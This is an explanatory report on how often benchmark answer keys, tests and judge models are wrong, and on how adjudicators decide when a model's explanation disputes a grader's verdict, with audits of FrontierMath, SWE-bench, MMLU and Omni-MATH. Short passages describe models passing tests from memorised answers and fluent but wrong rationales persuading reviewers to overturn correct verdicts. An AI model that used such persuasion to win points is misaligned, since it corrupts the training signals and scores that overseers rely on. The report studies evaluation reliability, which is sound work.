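# When a model's explanation is used to overturn the grader's verdict

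## What does it mean to overturn a grader's verdict?

Developers test and train language models by comparing the models' answers with a standard, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or a person's rating. Sometimes an answer doesn't meet the standard, the model explains its reasons, and a reader concludes that the standard was wrong. These disputes arise over benchmarks (shared sets of test questions), over the ratings used to train models, and in experiments where two models argue a question before a judge. Answer keys do contain mistakes, so the model's explanation is worth considering, but a fluent explanation can also persuade a reader to reject a correct answer in the key.

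One item from BEGIN, a dataset for checking whether a chatbot's reply agrees with a source passage, illustrates most parts of such a dispute. The passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016, and the reply is "She is the nominee in 2016." Three trained annotators had sorted BEGIN's replies by majority vote into those that follow from the passage, those that contradict it and those that do neither. The later TRUE benchmark reduced these categories to "consistent" and "inconsistent", and this reply was labeled "inconsistent". In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) gave the item to an ensemble of language models, which put the probability of "consistent" at 98%. Two experts then reviewed the passage and the reply without seeing either label, and agreed with the models.

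The *reference label* is the answer recorded as correct for an item, also called the answer key or gold label. Here it is "inconsistent". The *grader* is whatever compares a model's output with the standard and passes or fails it. For BEGIN, the grader only has to check whether two labels match, but a grader can also be a human rater, a second model or a program. Anthropic, for example, describes a grader for coding agents that runs unit tests on the software an agent has built. The grader's decision on one output is its *verdict*, in this case a fail. A *rationale* is the explanation a model gives for its answer, whether or not it shows how the model reached that answer. The *adjudicator* is the person or model that decides whether a disputed verdict stands.

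The models in the BEGIN case gave no rationale, since their prompts asked for a single token, 0 or 1. The researchers wrote the one-line reason printed beside the item, which is that the passage states the nomination outright. Two of the paper's authors adjudicated, which would be a concern in a harder case. Here they had only the passage and the reply to compare, and any reader can repeat the check in a few seconds.

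### What a successful dispute can show

After a verdict is overturned, the dataset's maintainers still have to find out what went wrong, because the repair depends on the cause. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) sort the faults of benchmark questions into incorrect answer keys, ambiguous questions and grading issues. Research on annotation adds label variation, where the only fault is assuming there is a single right label.

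A wrong key, or *label error*, is a reference label that is wrong under the task's own rules. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found one in SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. The question is how many bags of cookies there are, given 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, 28 cookies and 86 candies. The key was 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag. The maintainers can change the key to 14 and keep the question.

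Some questions can be read in several ways or contradict themselves. In a problem from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics questions, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer then divides 40 new cows among "the twenty stalls". A model might argue well for ten stalls or for twenty, but neither argument would establish a correct answer key. Vendrow and colleagues dropped such questions because they saw no simple way to fix many of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update to this benchmark of very hard mathematics problems corrected 135 of them and removed 12.

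A grader can also reject a right answer because of its format. Truong and colleagues report a case from GSM8K in which Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. Models that answered $7 passed, and models that answered $7.00 failed. The question and key are both correct, so a reviewer has to read the models' outputs to find the fault. Correcting it requires fixing the matching code and regrading every model. Such faults can outnumber all the others. Truong and colleagues judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions invalid as graded by one public leaderboard, and they attributed about 28 of these to the grader, one to a wrong key and one to an ambiguous question.

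*Label variation* occurs when competent annotators choose different labels and more than one is defensible. Barbara Plank, who coined the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), preferred it to "disagreement", which implies that the competing views cannot all hold. The remedy is to keep several labels. But annotators also make mistakes, so *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what annotators believe the label should be from how consistently they express that belief.

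In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used explanations to tell annotation errors from genuine disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 combinations of label and reason, including their own, with the names removed. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason. According to the first sentence of one pair, newspaper preprints may cost as little as 5 or 6 cents; according to the second, they can cost as much as $5. The annotator who had called this a contradiction rejected their own reason on rereading, but two of the three colleagues accepted it. The study therefore counted the label as an error, although a vote among the colleagues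 would have kept it. Removing all such errors lowered the average number of different labels per item only from about 1.8 to 1.5, but the researchers had drawn the items from a pool with known disagreement.

If maintainers mistake label variation for a wrong answer key and replace the key with the model's answer, they swap one defensible label for another. The model's score then rises even though its answers haven't improved.

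### How a dispute can end

The outcome depends on whether the verdict was correct and on whether the adjudicator keeps it.

| | Adjudicator drops the verdict | Adjudicator keeps the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict was wrong | Rightful overturn | Verdict wrongly upheld |
| Verdict was correct | Wrongful overturn | Verdict rightly upheld |

It was right to overturn the verdict on the Clinton item, but the experts upheld many disputed labels in BEGIN. The models disagreed with the reference label on 55 of the 160 sampled items. The experts found a label error in 34 of those 55 and stood by the original label in nearly all the rest.

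In a wrongful overturn, the adjudicator drops a correct verdict because of a wrong rationale. Adjudicators can make much the same mistake without seeing a rationale. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) showed crowd workers examples that a classifier had flagged, along with the recorded label and the one the classifier predicted. Even where all five workers agreed on a correction, the new label was occasionally wrong. A leaderboard doesn't show whether an overturn was rightful, since the model gains a point either way. A wrongly upheld verdict is even harder to notice, because neither the label nor the score changes.

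Nobody disputes a *false pass*, a wrong output that the grader accepts, because the developer already has the point and the reviewer sees a match. Truong and colleagues describe a similar case in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. One prompt, in Australian slang, asks for an unflattering character who is a South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds did better than models that understood the request.

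False passes also occur when the model and the key share a mistake. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question on which at least one of several models disagreed with the key. They point out that this misses any bad question on which all the models agree with the key, so their error counts are lower bounds. The experts in the BEGIN study likewise read only the disputed items and kept the original labels for the rest.

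Stronger models do not necessarily expose more bad answer keys. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled test images, larger classifiers scored higher than smaller ones against the original labels but lower against the corrected labels. The larger classifiers had learned the dataset's systematic errors more thoroughly. A language model that was not trained specifically on the dataset has less opportunity to learn those errors, though it may have seen the test items and their answers in its training text.

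### Where these disputes arise

A dataset audit can change a model's score and its place in a ranking. Truong and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. The adjudicators are often the benchmark's own maintainers. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether AI agents can reproduce scientific results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how an outside researcher sent its maintainers a far higher result than their own, helped by fixes to a few grading errors. The maintainers spent three days validating the result before declaring the benchmark solved.

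In training, the grader's verdict affects what the model learns. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): contractors rate sampled outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Overturning a verdict therefore changes the training signal, and a wrongful overturn may reward the explanation that caused it. Human ratings are also less certain than the answer key to an arithmetic problem. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that over 30% of examples in two public preference datasets contain disagreement, and that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. Raters also give false passes. Model-written critiques identified hundreds of errors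 in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

Debate is meant for questions where the judge has no reference label to consult. For tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements, after which a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge is both grader and adjudicator, so the verdict that an argument may overturn is the judge's own first opinion. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) defines as a single expert arguing for one answer. The judge's final verdict settles a decision, such as which answer to accept or whether to let a system take a proposed action.

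### Label-error detection before language models

Researchers were looking for wrong labels decades before these disputes. In 1972 Wilson used a nearest-neighbour classifier to screen training data and kept only the examples it classified correctly. By 2003 researchers were searching annotated text for near-identical phrases with different labels. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, which first appeared in 1999, Brodley and Friedl (2011) trained several classifiers on part of a dataset and had each one tag any remaining example whose label differed from its prediction. A majority filter discards an example if more than half of the classifiers tag it, and a consensus filter discards it only if all of them do.

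Brodley and Friedl distinguished throwing out good data from keeping bad data, which correspond to dropping a correct verdict and upholding a wrong one. Suppose that each of three classifiers independently makes either mistake with probability 0.2. The majority filter throws out a good example with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, and keeps a bad one just as often. The consensus filter throws out fewer good examples, with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, but keeps more bad ones, with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. These probabilities depend heavily on the classifiers making mistakes independently. If all three miss the same bad examples, a majority vote catches no more of them than a single classifier would.

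Northcutt and colleagues applied a later method, from *Confident Learning* (2019), to ten common test sets. A classifier that has not trained on a given example assigns a probability to each of its possible labels. From these probabilities, the method estimates how often each recorded label occurs with each true label, and hence what share of the labels is wrong. It flags that share of the examples, choosing those whose recorded label is least probable relative to the most probable alternative. Crowd workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average.

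A flag of this kind is a number without reasons, so the reviewer has to judge the picture or the sentence unaided. The dispute over the Clinton item was still of this older kind, although language models raised it. In the procedure of Truong and colleagues, by contrast, a model reads the question, the key and several sample answers, decides whether the question is valid and writes a short justification, so the experts only have to verify its reasoning. That saves a great deal of labour, but the experts then start from an argument that may be false. The models that McAleese and colleagues trained to find faults in code sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which the researchers warn could lead human reviewers to make mistakes.

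## How often are reference answers wrong?

Audits of well-known benchmarks have found faults in about 6% to more than 40% of the questions. The figures vary partly because benchmarks differ in quality, but also because auditors differ in how they choose questions and how closely they check them. Most auditors count every fault that makes a verdict unreliable, whether it lies in the question, the answer key or the grader. The rate of answer-key errors alone is lower, and few audits report it separately.

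### FrontierMath and the errors its reviewers missed

FrontierMath has the highest rate of wrong reference answers among these benchmarks, although expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. The research group Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians, who wrote new problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a large number or a symbolic expression. A script compares that answer with the recorded one, so one wrong digit in the recorded answer fails every model that solves the problem.

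In its June 2026 update, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and removed five. It corrected 12 of the 50 research-level problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Faults were about as common in Tier 4 (38%) as in the lower tiers (43%), but Epoch removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only five of the 128 in the lower tiers.

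Earlier estimates were much lower. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that a second review of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) gave the original estimate as 7%, covering fatal ambiguities in the question and faults in the key or the checking script. At that time, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

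Epoch estimated that the models of the day could solve at most 70% of Tiers 1 to 3, however many times they tried. Based on the 10% error rate, it attributed 10 percentage points of the remaining 30 to faulty problems and concluded that the other 20 were probably too hard for the models. At the 2026 error rate, faulty problems could have accounted for all 30.

Random sampling prevents bias in the choice of problems, but reviewers can still overlook errors. If 42% of the problems were already faulty in 2024, a sample of 20 would have contained about eight faulty ones, and the second reviewers would have caught roughly one in eight of them. The comparison is loose, because the benchmark was still growing in 2024 and Epoch AI may have changed its standard for what needs correcting. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical" in *The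 Epoch Brief* (2026), which suggests why reviewers might have missed them. A reviewer who finds the method sound can easily miss a slip in the last step, and redoing the whole calculation might take days.

A language model can redo such calculations at little expense, and Epoch used AI for the 2026 review. In a May notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after "a thorough human review", so by its own account people made the final decisions. The final count was higher than the May figure, perhaps because the review was still under way in May. Epoch did not name the model, describe the human reviewers or give the number of flags they rejected in either announcement. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how often the AI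 was wrong about a problem. They also cannot recheck most of the corrections, because Epoch has published only 12 of the problems.

Epoch AI had previously fixed errors as it found them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two such fixes from January 2026. In one case the grader was wrong, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and found that five versions of OpenAI's models had solved the problem. In the other case the problem statement was wrong, so Epoch corrected it and reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Two of them solved it. Tier 4 has 48 private problems, so each is worth about two percentage points. The full review five months later found faults in 19 Tier 4 problems.

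Epoch also found a misstated problem in the small public set. Several models had been correctly answering the question as printed, and a model that did so could defend its answer with a sound derivation. The reference answer might also be correct for the question the mathematician meant to ask, so the fix is to correct the problem's wording.

#### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which tests OpenAI's models among others. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the contributing mathematicians did not know the details. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in the first version, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, with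 solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions.

This access gives OpenAI an advantage in any dispute, because it can compare its models' answers with most of the answer key and object to particular entries, while its competitors see only a score. There is no clear sign that access raised OpenAI's scores. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those that Epoch had held back. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant.

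#### What the corrections did to the scores

Epoch AI found that scores rose for all models, so the old errors had hidden much of what the models could do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led both leaderboards at the release, reached 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI also found that the rankings stayed similar, whereas the GSM8K revision moved DeepSeek-R1 far up the ranking.

Higher scores don't confirm that the new answer keys are right, because scores would rise whether the reviewers had fixed real errors or had accepted a model's answer too readily. The best evidence for the corrections would be the reviewers' worked solutions, which Epoch cannot publish without revealing the problems.

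### Exams in many subjects

Experts can also estimate an error rate by rechecking questions regardless of how any model answered. For MMLU-Redux, 14 experts rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, taking 100 from each of its 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Because they did not start from the models' failures, they could also find faults in questions that every model passes.

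Error rates differ widely between subjects. In virology, the experts found errors in 57% of the questions they analyzed. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the virology rate is still far above the rate for the exam as a whole. Someone who knows only the overall rate will trust the virology key too much and most of the other keys slightly too little.

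Specialists can disagree about how many reference answers are wrong, as they did over Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research. It concluded that about 29% of the answers to text-only questions in those subjects were probably wrong. The exam's organizers then ran an expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported a disagreement rate of about 18%. The two figures measure different things, since an expert can disagree with a reference answer that is still defensible. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions whose answers had passed its checks.

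### Software tests that reject working code

Coding benchmarks use a set of tests instead of an answer key, and a faulty test can reject a program that works. SWE-bench takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a bug report or feature request with the change the developers made in response. The model is given the report or request and the old code, but not the tests. To pass, its change must satisfy tests that failed before the developers' change and must not break anything that already worked.

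The developers wrote many of these tests to check their own fix, and other correct fixes may fail them. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove problems with such tests. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI later called this set's error rate "relatively low".

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI returned to the benchmark when progress on it slowed, and audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 problems.

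The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accept only a particular implementation. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool called pyreverse read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A model can add the feature correctly but still fail because it gave the function another name, which causes an import error before the tests check the feature.

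In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description had left out. For example, a single change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues with one function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue described but failed the tests for the other two.

#### From the audited problems to the whole benchmark

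The 59.4% does not describe SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because OpenAI chose problems that its model kept failing. A test that rejects correct code makes failure more likely, so faulty problems collect in exactly this group. The audit supports a smaller figure for the full set:

- 59.4% of 138 problems is 82 problems.
- 82 of 500 problems is 16.4%.

At least 16% of the benchmark is therefore faulty, if the engineers judged the 82 correctly. A rate of 59.4% would be far too high for the whole set, because it would mean 297 faulty problems when the best models were already passing 80.9% of the benchmark.

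The other 362 problems probably contain faults too. A test that is too weak accepts wrong code, so an audit of failures is likely to miss it. A model may also pass an unfair test because it has seen the answer. OpenAI counted 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved although they looked almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which release had introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for at least some problems.

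A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a test is fair. If the benchmark's maintainers look only at the results, a problem that models solve from memory looks the same as a sound one.

#### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. By July it had withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

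In this audit, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

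The engineers had the problem statement, the tests and the developers' own solution when they formed that first opinion, which gave them some protection against a persuasive but mistaken analysis. But they saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and the estimate counts all 445 unflagged tasks as sound. If OpenAI had mixed in some unflagged tasks, it could have measured how often engineers call an ordinary task broken and how many broken tasks the filter had missed.

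The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so produce false passes. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher.

Models can also pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public set had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, the model with that score passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests can explain at most about 69 of these passes if the engineers identified the main faults correctly. In the rest, the model met a requirement that the engineers thought was missing, misleading or too strict, whether by a good guess, by following the conventions of the surrounding code or from memory. Removing the broken tasks would therefore remove some passes as well as some failures.

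OpenAI carried out both audits, and its own models compete on both benchmarks. It did publish examples from SWE-bench Verified in enough detail for other programmers to check, but outsiders cannot check most of FrontierMath.

### When the key is right and the judge model is wrong

Many mathematics benchmarks use a second model as the grader because the same answer can take several forms. The grader can make mistakes too, as a January 2026 revision of Omni-MATH, a set of competition-level problems, showed. The revised set, Omni-MATH-2, has edits to 647 problems, or 14.6% of the total. The maintainers made these edits partly to display formulas properly and to let automated judges handle the questions, so the share of problems with a wrong answer key may be much smaller than 14.6%.

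The maintainers also marked 247 problems as unsuitable for grading against a single exact answer. They tested five leading models on the other 4,181 and had two judge models, Omni-Judge (from the original benchmark) and GPT-5 mini, grade the answers. The choice of judge changed both the models' scores and their ranking. People then examined cases from clean questions where the two judges had disagreed, and found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of them.

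That percentage applies only to answers on which the judges disagreed. If they had disagreed on 5% of all answers, for example, Omni-Judge's mistakes in those cases would have affected about 4.8% of all answers. Comparing the two judges would not reveal any further mistakes that both made.

A model's objection to an Omni-Judge verdict may therefore be correct even when the answer key is too. In that case, the explanation only needs to show that the model's answer is equivalent to the key, which is usually far easier to check than a claim that the key is wrong. An adjudicator who responded by changing the key could introduce a label error when the only mistake was in the grading.

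### Rates for whole benchmarks and for selected cases

The third column of the table below gives rates for whole benchmarks. The fourth gives rates among cases that the auditors selected because a model had failed, a filter had flagged them, or two judges had disagreed.

| Benchmark | What the auditors checked | Share of the whole benchmark | Share of the selected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2024 | A random subsample | About 5% with errors | – |
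| FrontierMath, 2026 | The full set of 350 problems | 42% corrected or removed | – |
| MMLU | 100 questions from each of 57 subjects | An estimated 6.49% with errors | – |
| Omni-MATH-2, problems | The full set of 4,428 problems | 14.6% edited, for any reason | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 public tasks by automated filter, then the 286 flagged tasks in depth | 27.4% or 34.1% broken, depending on the review | 70% or 87% of flagged tasks |
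| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not consistently solve them | At least 16.4% faulty | 59.4% of the 138 problems |
| Omni-MATH-2, grading | Clean questions on which two judge models disagreed | Not measured | Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% |

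## When a model disagrees with the reference answer, how often is the model right?

Disagreement between a model and a reference label is a good reason to recheck the label, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong. In the audits below, the share of flagged items with a real fault ranges from 24% to 98%. That share depends on how accurate the model is, how many of the dataset's labels are wrong, and how confident the model is in its answer.

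### A formula for yes/no questions

Suppose that every question has only two possible answers. Let *e* be the share of reference labels that are wrong, and *a* the model's accuracy, meaning the share of questions it answers correctly. When the model and the label disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the probabilities are:

- label wrong and model right: *e* × *a*
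- label right and model wrong: (1 − *e*) × (1 − *a*)

The probability that the label is wrong, given a disagreement, is therefore:

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*))

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on a set of 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong labels. It disagrees with the label on the 45 mislabelled questions it answers correctly, and on the 95 correctly labelled questions it gets wrong. The model is therefore right in only 45 of 140 disagreements. A reviewer who always accepted the model's answer would fix 45 labels but replace 95 correct labels with wrong ones.

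| Wrong labels (*e*) | Model accuracy (*a*) | Disagreements per 1,000 questions | Disagreements in which the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 140 | 45 (32%) |
| 5% | 98% | 68 | 49 (72%) |
| 20% | 90% | 260 | 180 (69%) |

When a model disagrees with the answer key, the model is right most of the time only if it makes fewer mistakes than the key. A model with 98% accuracy makes 20 mistakes per 1,000 questions. If the key contains 50, the model is usually right when the two disagree. This holds even if their errors are not independent, because mistakes they share cause no disagreement and drop out of both counts.

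Nobody knows either number before an audit. The model's score, 93.2% in the second row of the table, is only its rate of agreement with the key. If the key were perfect, a model that was 93.2% accurate would get the same score and be wrong every time it disagreed with the key.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the model's answer and the reference answer can differ and both be wrong. Showing that the reference answer is wrong therefore doesn't show that the model is right.

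### When the model and the key share mistakes

The formula assumes that the model is as accurate on mislabelled questions as on the rest. But a misleading phrase may lead the annotator and the model to the same wrong answer, which produces a false pass.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. The same algebra applies to a model and an answer key. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the probability that both are wrong is:

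*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With independent errors, *ρ* is zero and only the product *p*₁*p*₂ remains. In the example with 50 wrong labels and 100 model errors, the model and the answer key would share five mistakes. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to about 25. The model then correctly answers only 25 of the 50 questions with wrong labels and still makes 75 mistakes on questions with correct labels, so it is right in 25% of the disputes instead of 32%. If it shared all 50 of the key's mistakes, it would be wrong in every dispute. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the answers of two language models, so 0.3 is plausible for a dataset whose labels came from a model. The correlation may be lower for labels written by people.

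A model trained on a dataset's own labels is especially likely to share their errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 labelled documents in which wrong labels are common and systematic, because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A classifier trained on these labels learned the same errors. Confident learning, the method Northcutt and colleagues used on ten test sets, then gave high scores to the wrong labels, so the auditors had to rely on human review.

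A language model may also have memorized a public answer key. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) suggests a test for this, for a task where the model picks the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. If the key's maintainers correct some labels, a model that memorized the old key should lose accuracy on exactly those items, because it will keep giving the old answers.

#### Why a vote among models can mislead

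When several models reject a label, they may be making the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. Two models that both missed a question would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance, but two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Errors were more correlated among accurate models than among weak ones. On an exam in Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

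In an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, the answer key was usually right even when at least half of the models agreed on a different answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check about 1,000 of these disagreements against authoritative sources, and people validated its findings. The key was right in 65.4% of the cases, while the models were right and the key wrong in 23.8%. Both were wrong in 1.6%, and most of the remaining cases were uncertain.

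### How experts settled 182 disagreements

Nahum and colleagues, whose study supplied the Clinton example, measured how often experts side with the models over the reference answers. They took a random sample of 160 items from each of four datasets for judging whether one text is consistent with another. The datasets contain news summaries (MNBM), chatbot replies (BEGIN), claims to check against Wikipedia (VitaminC), and paraphrases (PAWS).

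The researchers ran GPT-4 and PaLM 2, both from 2023, on every item with four differently worded prompts. They averaged the eight probabilities for each item and took the more likely label as the models' combined answer. (They also ran two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, for comparison.) When the combined answer differed from the reference label, the two expert authors labelled the item independently, in shuffled order and without seeing either answer. They then discussed the items they disagreed on. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

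| Dataset | Disagreements among 160 items | Label errors the experts found | Share in which the experts sided with the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 63 | 27 | 43% |
| BEGIN | 55 | 34 | 62% |
| VitaminC | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| PAWS | 36 | 10 | 28% |
| All four | 182 | 84 | 46% |

The models were right in most disagreements only on BEGIN, where the experts found 34 wrong labels and at most 21 mistakes by the models. On PAWS, the experts found 10 wrong labels and at most 26 mistakes by the models. The models disagreed most often with MNBM's labels but were wrong in most of those cases, so a high rate of disagreement didn't mean that the labels were especially bad. The samples are small, so the true share of disagreements in which the models were right on VitaminC could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and would probably be right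 in a larger share of the same disagreements.

#### Confidence

When the models disagreed with the reference label, they were more likely to be right if their confidence was high. Confidence here means the average probability they assigned to their preferred label, not how sure they said they were. When it exceeded 95%, the reference label was wrong in more than two-thirds of the disagreements.

A maintainer with little time could therefore review only the confident disagreements, but would miss many errors. Nahum and colleagues sorted the disagreements into five groups of about equal size, two of which had confidence above 95%. If two-thirds of the labels in those two groups were wrong, they contained about 49 of the 84 label errors, and the other 35 were among the less confident disagreements, where roughly one label in three was wrong.

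Confidence also predicted the experts' agreement better for some models than for others. Their agreement with Llama 3 rose clearly with its confidence, but the trend was flatter for Mistral.

#### The experts' own disagreements

The experts labelled 222 items and agreed on only 75.7% of them before discussion. They disagreed on about 54 items, even though the task only requires comparing two short texts. Discussion raised their agreement to 93.2%, leaving about 15 items unresolved. In 69% of the changes, an expert who had called a text consistent switched to inconsistent, typically because the other had spotted a contradiction. A single expert would probably have missed some of these contradictions, which might have changed the results in the table.

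Less careful adjudicators would not have helped much. The researchers also paid crowd workers to label 100 items from each dataset, three workers per item. The workers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Even when all three called a text consistent, both the original and final labels were "inconsistent" in 37.9% of cases.

The researchers repeated part of the study on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that both crowd workers and experts had rated from 1 to 5. They used the crowd's ratings as the reference labels and compared them with ratings from two newer models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Where the models and the crowd differed by more than one point, the experts' ratings were usually closer to the models', even when the models' confidence was low. This fits the formula, since a model that disagrees with the labels is right more often when the labels are poor.

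### Finding faulty questions from many models' scores

Truong and colleagues look for faulty questions without asking whether any particular model is right. They start with a table of results, in which each row is a model, each column is a question, and each entry is 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If the average score is a good summary of a model's ability, the chance of a pass should follow a simple curve known as the Rasch model:

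P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *z*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. A more able model is more likely to answer any question correctly, so models that pass one question should also tend to pass the others. A wrong answer key can reverse this pattern, because strong models give the correct answer and fail, while some weaker models happen to give the key's wrong answer and pass.

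For each question, the researchers calculate how strongly passing it correlates with passing each of the others, and average the results. They then send the 50 questions with the lowest averages to an expert. In the best of nine benchmarks, the expert confirmed faults in 42 of the 50, giving the method a *precision* (the share of flagged questions that prove faulty) of 84%. An earlier audit had found faults in 88 of 997 GSM8K questions, so 50 questions drawn at random from GSM8K would include only four or five faulty ones.

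The 84% includes ambiguous questions and grading faults, so it doesn't mean a model's answer should have replaced the key 84% of the time. The method also needs results from many different models. In tests on GSM8K, its precision rose as the researchers added models from more developers, and they recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. It can't detect a wrong key if every model fails the question, because the question then doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. It may also flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark.

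*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a related method to the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels. Among all flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

These methods probably do better than the cybersecurity audit's majority rule because they account for the models' abilities. On a hard question with a tempting wrong option, most models may choose that option, and a majority rule would then flag the question even though the strongest models should still do better on it than the weakest.

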